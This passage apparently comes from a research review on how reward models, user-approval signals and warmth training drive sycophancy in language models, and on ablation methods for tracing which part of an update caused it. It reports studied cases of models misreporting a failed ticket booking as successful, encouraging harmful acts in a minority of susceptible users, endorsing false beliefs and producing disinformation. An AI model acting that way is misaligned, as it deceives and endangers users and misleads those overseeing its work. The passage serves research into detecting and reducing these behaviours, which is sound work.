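All these results assume ideal conditions, in which raters supply unlimited comparisons, the reward model is flexible enough to learn from them perfectly, and training reaches the exact optimum. Commercial reward models learn from limited data, and an assistant trained hard against one can exploit errors in its scores that are unrelated to raters' preferences. The best-of-N theorem needs fewer assumptions because it describes exactly how answers are selected under whatever reward the developer uses.

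The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns on one prompt can affect its responses to others. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that a dataset in which many users are right may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. If so, sycophancy could increase even though raters never favoured agreement with a false claim. The theory does not account for this mechanism, and an audit restricted to users' mistakes would not find it.

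### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether positive tilts occur in practice. They took questions from general-knowledge benchmarks and added pressure from the user, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is...") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

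The reward tilt was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The challenges produced slightly more positive tilts than the suggestions, and the three reward models gave similar results despite their different sizes.

To test the prediction about behaviour, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from another model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the tilt measured on one set of answers correctly predicted the direction of change in another. The researchers also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

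The share of 30 to 40% is less certain. The two sets of instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model that gives higher scores to confident or encouraging prose would then appear to favour agreement. The researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct. In one, the user guesses that the assistant's favourite colour is blue.

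The share of prompts with a positive tilt also doesn't determine whether sycophancy rises overall. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a tilt of +1, the other 65% have a tilt of −0.4, and the starting rate of sycophancy is the same on every prompt. The average tilt is +0.09, so weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic on average, even though most prompts have a negative tilt.

Stronger reward models have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user and counted how often the model preferred the wrong answer. The models did so on 24% to 63% of the questions, and the model that led the ranking did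 so on 31%.

Three of these reward models came from the same developer and the same training process, but used different underlying networks. Their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%, and the smallest network did worst. Another recent model, from a different developer, reached 58%, close to the 63% of the oldest one tested. All five reward models had the bias, but its size depended heavily on how the developer had built the model. Companies do not publish the reward models behind their commercial assistants, so outsiders cannot tell where in this range those models fall, or whether they are better than all five.

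### Can better preference data remove the bias?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that the problem comes from asking raters which of two answers is better. An answer's quality depends on accuracy, tone, detail, the user's expertise and much else, all of which affect one another, but the rater must reduce them to a single choice. Agreement with the user tends to go along with apparent quality, so these choices still reflect it and the model learns it. "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem", Cheng writes, because the flaw is in the structure of the signal. If this were true, every version trained on human preferences would have the same incentive to agree, and no update could be wholly to blame.

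Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion through game theory in *Epistemic Traps*. They show that a learner that cannot tell approval from accuracy may settle into sycophancy, because its agreeable answers attract feedback that confirms its mistaken model of what people want. In their analysis, though, some ranges of reward lead to safe behaviour instead.

Cheng is right that collecting more of the same data won't help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent errors centred on the true preference average out as the data grow, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. They are concerned with raters worn down by distressing work, and they offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no results. The same arithmetic applies when raters share a taste for agreement. If they favour answers that agree with the user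 60% of the time, a million comparisons will measure that 60% more precisely than a thousand would, and the reward model will learn it more faithfully.

The larger claim does not follow. A comparison can lose a lot of information without the loss favouring agreement. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the theorem Cheng cites in support allows a tilt either towards or away from agreement. Shapira and colleagues found no tilt towards agreement on most of the prompts they tested. Cheng's position paper reports no experiments of its own.

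The best evidence on this point comes from Meta's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset rated by crowdworkers, 8.6 in one rated by users of a public website, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often graded equally agreeable.

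When the grader judged a moral or interpersonal claim invalid, the website's users favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. The bias thus depends on who rates the answers, what they see and what the developer asks them to judge. The study didn't involve training models on these datasets, so it doesn't show how much less sycophantic an assistant trained on Community Alignment would be.

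Developers can also reduce a reward model's preference for agreement by adding comparisons designed to do so, but the correction can easily go too far. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which neither was sycophantic, rewrote the losing answer to make it sycophantic, and kept it as the loser. Reward models trained further on these pairs chose sycophantic answers less often. However, the original models had already favoured such answers a little less than human raters did, so the extra training overcorrected and raised their disagreement with human raters from 40.6% to 44.4% of cases.

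Replacing human raters does not reliably remove the preference for agreement. Cheng recommends asking what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better, and points to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise answers against written principles. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also presents its results as support for feedback from rules or models. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial models to judge pairs of answers, the models chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

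Written criteria can introduce the bias as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that promoted either one of these values or its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000, as expected if optimisation amplifies a bias. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

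### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the raters' bias in place and cancelling its effect. The developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty for a given prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's endorsing answers and m₀ is the average over its correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the example where endorsing answers score 1 and corrections score 0, with β at 1, λ comes to exactly 1. Both kinds of answer then earn the same reward, and endorsement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. The researchers proved that, of all the models that endorse the mistake no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The developer therefore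 gives up as little as possible of whatever else the reward teaches.

The penalty only stops training from increasing sycophancy. A model that already endorsed mistakes 30% of the time will still do so, which is a serious limit if much of the behaviour begins in pretraining or fine-tuning. Setting a separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of sycophancy steady, but the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

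They did not test the penalty themselves, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. A language model then commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As the number of comments to choose from grew, up to 32, the comment with the highest ordinary reward followed the user's opinion more closely, while the one with the highest penalised reward followed it less closely. The test concerned praise for poems, where no answer is strictly false, and it did not measure whether the comments became less useful in other ways.

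A penalty also requires a way to tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues tried removing the part of a reward model's internal activity that tracked agreement with the user, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. The penalty in the theory avoids this problem by applying only when the user is wrong, but the developer must then know when the user is wrong. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a business plan or a quarrel with a relative. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may also learn forms of endorsement that the detector misses, such as leaving out an objection.

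A penalty that works for one version may fail for the next, because the right λ depends on the reward, the starting model and the optimisation pressure, and an update can change any of them. Suppose a developer keeps λ and β at 1, and an update raises the tilt from 1 to 1.5. Endorsement then rises from 30% to 41% despite the penalty.

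## Experiments that train models on approval or warmth

In theory, rewarding approval can make a model agree more, but the effect depends on the reward and the starting model. Several groups have deliberately created the suspected incentive by training models to win approval or sound warm, then measured what changed.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Training a model on approval can teach it to agree with users only if people prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in comparisons Anthropic had collected from paid raters. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those labels. The model correctly predicted the choice in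 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

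In a separate test, raters chose between a response that persuasively endorsed a misconception and one that explained the mistake. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible. These raters were judging someone else's mistake, so the test measured how well they recognised a falsehood more than how much they liked being agreed with.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to talk with an assistant for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. One version of the assistant endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people rated the endorsing version's answers 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also trusted it more, although it left them surer that they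 had been right and less willing to make amends. Two experiments with written scenarios and 1,605 participants gave similar results.

One of the scenario experiments varied the tone of the answers separately from endorsement. A warm, human-like style had no detectable effect on rated quality or willingness to return, whereas endorsement raised both. Users therefore seem to give higher ratings when told they are right, beyond any effect of friendly wording.

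The study compared endorsement only with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism. The researchers considered a neutral condition, but people often read neutral answers as approval. Participants also only said whether they would be willing to return, after a single session, and all of them lived in the United States.

Some kinds of sycophancy may earn no approval. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating assistants, links excitement, one facet of sycophancy, to positive views of the assistant, but finds no such link for obsequiousness. A model trained on approval might therefore become more enthusiastic without becoming more obsequious.

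### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

In their other experiments, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, an assistant it released in 2023. That reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

In the first experiment, an earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers became less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored, it consistently picked less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. The ordinary reward model therefore discouraged some kinds of agreement, but less than it could have.

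The second experiment measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. As training progressed, the model's comments on an argument depended more on whether the user liked it, and the model repeated more of users' mistakes about poems. The same reward model had reduced one of these behaviours when it was used to select answers, but increased it when used in training. The experiments differed in starting model, prompts and optimisation method, any of which could explain the reversal.

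A third test used answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the most plausible misconceptions, the answer the reward model picked from 4,096 still endorsed the mistake about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers.

The reinforcement learning result comes from Anthropic's own reward and training run, so it is unusually close to a real product. But it is a before-and-after comparison, with no second run under a different reward. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward cannot have created all of its sycophancy.

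### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback, the kind of signal that OpenAI later blamed in part for the problems with its GPT-4o update. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users, talking to the model and rating its answers. Training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated the cycle with fresh conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

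Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when they learned of the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.

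The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This comparison is stronger than a before-and-after test because both groups talked to the same trained model, so a general decline from training could not explain the difference.

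Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the harmful training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they matched the original model's. A clean result on general prompts is therefore weak evidence that an update has not taught a model to exploit a minority of users.

Mixing in general safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests. One of the two safety datasets came from the same Anthropic collection in which Sharma and colleagues had found a mild preference for agreement, so it may have been poorly suited to reducing the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

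### Training for warmth

A developer may also make an assistant more agreeable without rewarding approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 donated ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's answers in a warmer style. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

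A preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives the rewriting instructions for GPT-4o, which were to preserve every factual detail, validate the user's feelings, and write as if to a trusted friend. The training data therefore contained many examples of emotional validation, but should have contained few new endorsements of false claims.

The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average, on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Since the gap was already about 7 points when the user expressed no belief or emotion, only about 4 of those 11 points reflect an extra tendency to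 yield to the user.

To check whether any fine-tuning would raise error rates in the same way, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. The comparison is cleanest for the two open models, whose warm and cold versions were trained with identical settings. For GPT-4o, the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version because its training was less stable.

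Later work disputes how much of the damage came from warmth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the decline after fine-tuning on ShareGPT, the same collection of donated conversations, to the change in data rather than to the warm rewriting. It bases this on controls trained on the same data.

The cold control does not rule this out. The cold models were trained on the same conversations without a similar decline, but a terse style may itself improve accuracy, which would hide any damage from the data. Training on the original answers measures that damage better. The gap between the warm and cold models is still good evidence that style affects accuracy, but it may overstate the harm of adding warmth to an ordinary assistant.

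The newer paper also used reinforcement learning to increase empathy. The models became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at being honest about beliefs, so the trade-off isn't limited to one dataset or to supervised fine-tuning.

Sycophancy may still be avoidable in warm models. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, compared system prompts on four recent models. One prompt asked for warmth in proportion to the situation and told the model to hold its position under pressure. It reduced sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, without making either model worse at giving appropriate validation. A strictly factual prompt reduced sycophancy further, but it made the models fail much more often to give appropriate validation. These results come from changing instructions, not training, but they show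 that a model can be warm without agreeing so often.

### Training to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing audience members with 20 different personalities, chose between pairs of messages. In one version of the training, the models learned to reproduce the winning messages and to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after this training.

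| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

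Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell while its posts became more popular with the audience.

Some of the increases are too small to interpret on their own. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches to 13 across 1,024 products, which chance could easily explain. Its pitches also became barely more persuasive, so the pursuit of approval doesn't convincingly explain the rise. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

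El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones. Adding a control trained on randomly picked messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the general finding. In its experiments, reinforcement learning for persuasion alone led to misaligned behaviour that nobody had asked for, and safeguards reduced it. But both papers are about persuasion, and a model can mislead an audience without agreeing with it, so they are better evidence about the side effects of seeking approval than about sycophancy.

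### Simulated users and small models

The main objection to the experiments by Williams and colleagues and by El and Zou is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful answers, and the model then learned the behaviour those users rewarded. This shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic.

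Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of real users to behave this way, since 2% was enough. They also cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. El and Zou checked one of their results with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that people were rewarding the misrepresentation.

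*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that real users gave to an assistant's answers. Across ten past updates, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users reacted that way. The developers warned that, used alone, the reward model would give too much weight to positive tone. Real approval can therefore provide a strong but narrow training signal. Whether training on it would also teach a model to endorse false beliefs is a separate question.

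The other common objection, that the models were small, is an unconvincing reason on its own to dismiss the results. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are far smaller than leading commercial assistants, and a more capable model might respond differently to the same reward. But Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training reduced accuracy in GPT-4o as well as in the smaller models. The size of the effects in the leading models of late 2026 is much less certain.

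The size of the effect also depends on how directly the reward favours agreement. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, grading criteria that emphasised desirable-sounding values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of answers, only 2 points more than the 37.89% under neutral criteria. Williams and colleagues saw far more extreme behaviour because their simulated users rewarded it directly.

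### Sufficient cause and actual cause

The training experiments show that approval-based signals were sufficient to produce manipulation, deception or excessive agreement in some of the models tested. They do not show that such signals would have the same effect under other conditions, or that one caused the behaviour seen in a particular product. To show that a signal caused it, an investigator needs evidence that the behaviour would have been absent or weaker without that signal.

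Commercial training differs from most of these experiments because it includes other signals that counteract approval. Williams and colleagues' main experiments rewarded approval alone, whereas OpenAI combined users' ratings with several other signals. In the earlier example with two signals, approval increased agreement only once its weight passed 0.4. An experiment that gives approval all the weight cannot show whether a product is above or below such a threshold. Safety data did not prevent harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments, so other signals may not either, though one aimed directly at sycophancy might do better.

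Different causes can also produce the same behaviour. Warmth training made GPT-4o more likely to endorse false beliefs, even though it used no approval signal. In OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models Yang and colleagues tested, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which followed preference-based training. This method usually scores answers by automatic checks, not by whether people like them. Sycophancy in a product is therefore not enough to show that users' approval caused it.

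Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawn update and describe the problem as "a broader, systematic challenge rather than an isolated incident". Their experiments make this more plausible by showing that a change in personality can increase a model's agreement with false beliefs. But OpenAI's update combined several changes, and the experiments cannot show how much each one contributed to the problem.

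In these experiments, warmth training increased errors even when users expressed no opinion, and increased them most when users sounded sad. Training on thumbs ratings produced harm mainly among users who rewarded it. If a suspect version showed one of these patterns and the previous version did not, the developer would have reason to remove the corresponding part of the training first. The pattern alone would not establish the cause, because none of the experiments trained the same model separately on warmth and on approval and compared the resulting errors.

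## Ablations that take an update apart

To find out which part of an update caused a behaviour, a developer can rebuild the update with one part removed or reversed and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Unlike the experiments on approval and warmth, this method, called ablation, tests the part inside the actual product, alongside everything else that went into it.

### Adding changes, removing them, or testing every combination

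Suppose an update makes three changes to an assistant's training. Change A adds a reward for users' approval, B adds new example conversations, and C lowers the weight on accuracy. The developer trains one version for each combination of these changes and counts how often each version endorses a user's mistake. The figures are invented.

| None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
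|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 30% |

The simplest design adds one change at a time to the old version. A raises the rate by 2 points, B raises it by 1, and C doesn't change it. If these effects were additive, the whole update would have a rate of 13%, but its rate is 30%.

The developer can also start from the new version and remove one change at a time. Removing A lowers the rate by 19 points, removing B by 16 and removing C by 10. These drops add up to 45 points, although the update raised the rate by only 20.

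Both sets of figures are correct. Adding A to the old version shows what A does alone, while removing it from the new version shows what it does alongside B and C. C has no effect alone, but removing it from the update would halve the rise.

The discrepancy comes from interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation software, gives the usual formula for an interaction, which is the result with both changes, minus the result with each one alone, plus the result with neither. For A and B this is 20 − 12 − 11 + 10, or 7 points. With C present throughout, the interaction is 30 − 14 − 11 + 10, or 15 points, so C more than doubles it. Changes acting alone account for only 3 of the update's 20 points.

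A developer that tested the three changes only separately, and blocked any that added more than 3 points, would approve all of them and release an update that adds 20. Similarly, OpenAI's April 2025 changes could have been harmful in combination even if, as OpenAI said, each looked beneficial alone. Testing the combined update takes no extra training, because the developer has to build that version anyway.

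Whether two changes interact can also depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose that each of two changes alone raises sycophancy from 10% to 20%, and together they raise it to 36%. Adding the percentage-point increases predicts only 30%, so the changes appear to interact. But each change alone multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.25, and doing so twice gives exactly 36%, so measured in odds they do not interact. In the idealised theory of preference-based training, two rewards that each favour endorsement by a fixed amount would combine this way without affecting each other. The example with A, B and C does not have this problem, because multiplying the odds still predicts only about 13%.

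### Dividing the rise between the changes

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 20 points among the changes so that the shares add up to the total. The developer imagines introducing the changes one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each change adds in each order, and averages those amounts for each change.

Three changes can be added in six orders. A adds 2 points in each of the two orders where it comes first, 9 when it follows B alone, 4 when it follows C alone, and 19 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average is 55/6, or about 9.2 points. The same calculation gives about 7.2 for B and 3.7 for C.

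These shares are a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but they are a poor guide to fixing the behaviour. C's share is 3.7 points, yet dropping C would lower the rate by 10. The shares also depend on how the developer groups the changes. If one team made both A and C and the developer counts them as a single change, B's share rises from 7.2 to 8.5, even though the models behave the same.

These methods, like a rollback, don't explain the old version's 10%. To explain it, the developer would have to ablate something older than the update, such as a reward signal used to train both versions.

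### Why full designs are expensive

Testing every combination of k changes takes 2 to the power k training runs, or 8 for three changes, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Testing single additions or single removals takes only k runs beyond the version the developer already has.

The developer also has to repeat runs, because training involves chance. A random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies of each model on each dataset with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores for copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling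 error that researchers usually report. Asking more test questions does not reduce the variation between runs.

Suppose results from runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. To measure A's 2-point effect on the old version with a standard error of 1 point, the developer needs eight runs with A and eight without. Running each of the eight combinations eight times would take 64 runs.

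A full design needs fewer runs if the developer mainly wants average effects, because every run helps estimate the effect of every change. Running each combination twice takes 16 runs, eight with A and eight without. Comparing those two groups gives A's average effect across the combinations with the same standard error of 1 point, and the same 16 runs give B's and C's average effects equally precisely.

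*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) divided a set of arithmetic exercises into eight groups and trained a small model on each of the 256 possible subsets, with three seeds for each. Exercises with three and four operators contributed most to solving five-operator problems early in training, but five-operator exercises became more important later. Some interactions between pairs of groups also changed sign. A developer that shortens its ablation runs to save money could therefore blame the wrong part of an update.

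### Cheaper substitutes

The developer can save money by training only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. With A, B and C, these could be the three versions with a single change and the version with all three. The average effect of A would then appear to be (12 + 30)/2 − (11 + 10)/2, or 10.5 points, compared with 8.5 in the full design. The extra 2 points come from the interaction between B and C, which the half design cannot separate from A's effect.

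Testing only a fraction of the possible combinations works better when an update contains more changes. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components in eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that each component's effect could be separated from interactions between pairs. Such a design still cannot separate single effects from three-way interactions, which contribute 8 of the 20 points in the invented update.

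Developers can also avoid training on some combinations of data by averaging models. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) trains separate models on parts of a dataset and reuses them to simulate many combinations. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) states the assumption behind a similar method, that averaging the weights of separately trained models gives roughly the same model as training on the mixed data. This assumption is risky when the suspected cause is an interaction, because if training on one dataset changes what the model learns from another, models trained separately on each will not show it.

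Shapley values can also be approximated without retraining. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) takes a method for estimating the contributions of training data during a single run and extends it to Adam, a common training algorithm.

The easiest ablation is to switch off part of a finished system. This gives an exact test of a line in a system prompt, which the developer can delete, but not of something the model has already learned from. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) cautions that removing a component after training is not the same as training without it. A model trained without one reward signal might have learned the same behaviour from another.

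### Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code, its programming assistant, published on 23 April 2026, shows how ablation works on a real product. The investigation covered three changes: a lower default for reasoning, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, were unaffected, which was strong evidence that the cause lay outside model training.

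Only two of the changes overlapped, although their effects looked like one broad decline. The lower reasoning default and the bug were both active for about 12 days, until Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. It fixed the bug on 10 April, added the length limit on 16 April and removed it on 20 April. The length limit therefore cannot explain complaints from March, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback.

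The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made this harder, and one of them hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An ablation would not have helped until the test sessions included a long pause, because removing a faulty component changes nothing in sessions where the fault never occurs.

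The length instruction set a limit of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final answers, unless a task needed more detail. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. A later line-by-line ablation, which used a broader set of evaluations, linked the instruction to a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Testing both models mattered because Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the instruction. A comparison of Claude Code before and after 16 April would have mixed the effects of the new model and the new prompt. The older model had not changed, so its drop suggested that the prompt was the cause.

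The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic reported the drop from one evaluation out of a larger set, and one test among many may show a drop by chance, although a matching result in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also wrote that the instruction had done harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the 3% measures its effect within that prompt, and the effect could be smaller in another.

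InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes an outside audit that supported the complaints. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both the reasoning default and the bug could produce these symptoms, so only someone who could switch them off separately could tell how much each contributed.

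### The dispute over base models

Researchers who suspect a whole stage of training can compare the checkpoints saved before and after it. This takes less compute than retraining, but it is a weaker test than an ablation because a stage changes the data, the training method and much else at once. Huang and Cai acknowledge that such comparisons in their own survey show when a behaviour changed, but not which part of the stage changed it.

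An early comparison of this kind, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), started a long dispute. Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinion on a question, and then asked the question. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The number of reinforcement learning steps made little difference, and models with no reinforcement learning agreed too. If this held generally, the preference for agreement would come from pretraining.

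The writer nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, and its successor davinci-002 scored 53.5%. Larger size and newer training data made little difference. An OpenAI employee then tried the GPT-4 base model, which scored 56.7%. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

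The discussion that followed ruled out several explanations for the disagreement. Perez suggested that one analysis had averaged the model's probabilities while the other had counted the questions on which agreement was more likely, but recalculating the results made little difference. Using Anthropic's exact prompt wording moved davinci only to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Others suspected that Anthropic's "base" models had already learned to imitate an assistant, but Perez said they had not.

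The remaining candidate is a difference in pretraining text, and later base models give this some support. Yang and colleagues found that the base models of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 agreed with the user 71 to 72% of the time on the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues' paper. But they graded written answers, whereas nostalgebraist read the probabilities of the options, so the gap between 54% and 72% may partly reflect the difference in method.

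### Is a base model still free of assistant training?

Newer base models may have learned from assistants before any fine-tuning. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five families of models with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a wrong suggestion from the user or mislabelled examples. In four families, the base model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 4% as often as the finished assistant. In the fifth, Qwen2.5, the base model switched more often than the assistant. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This may explain the exception, but Gupta and colleagues could not test it.

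In OLMo 2, for which every checkpoint was available, the rate of switching rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change between any two stages.

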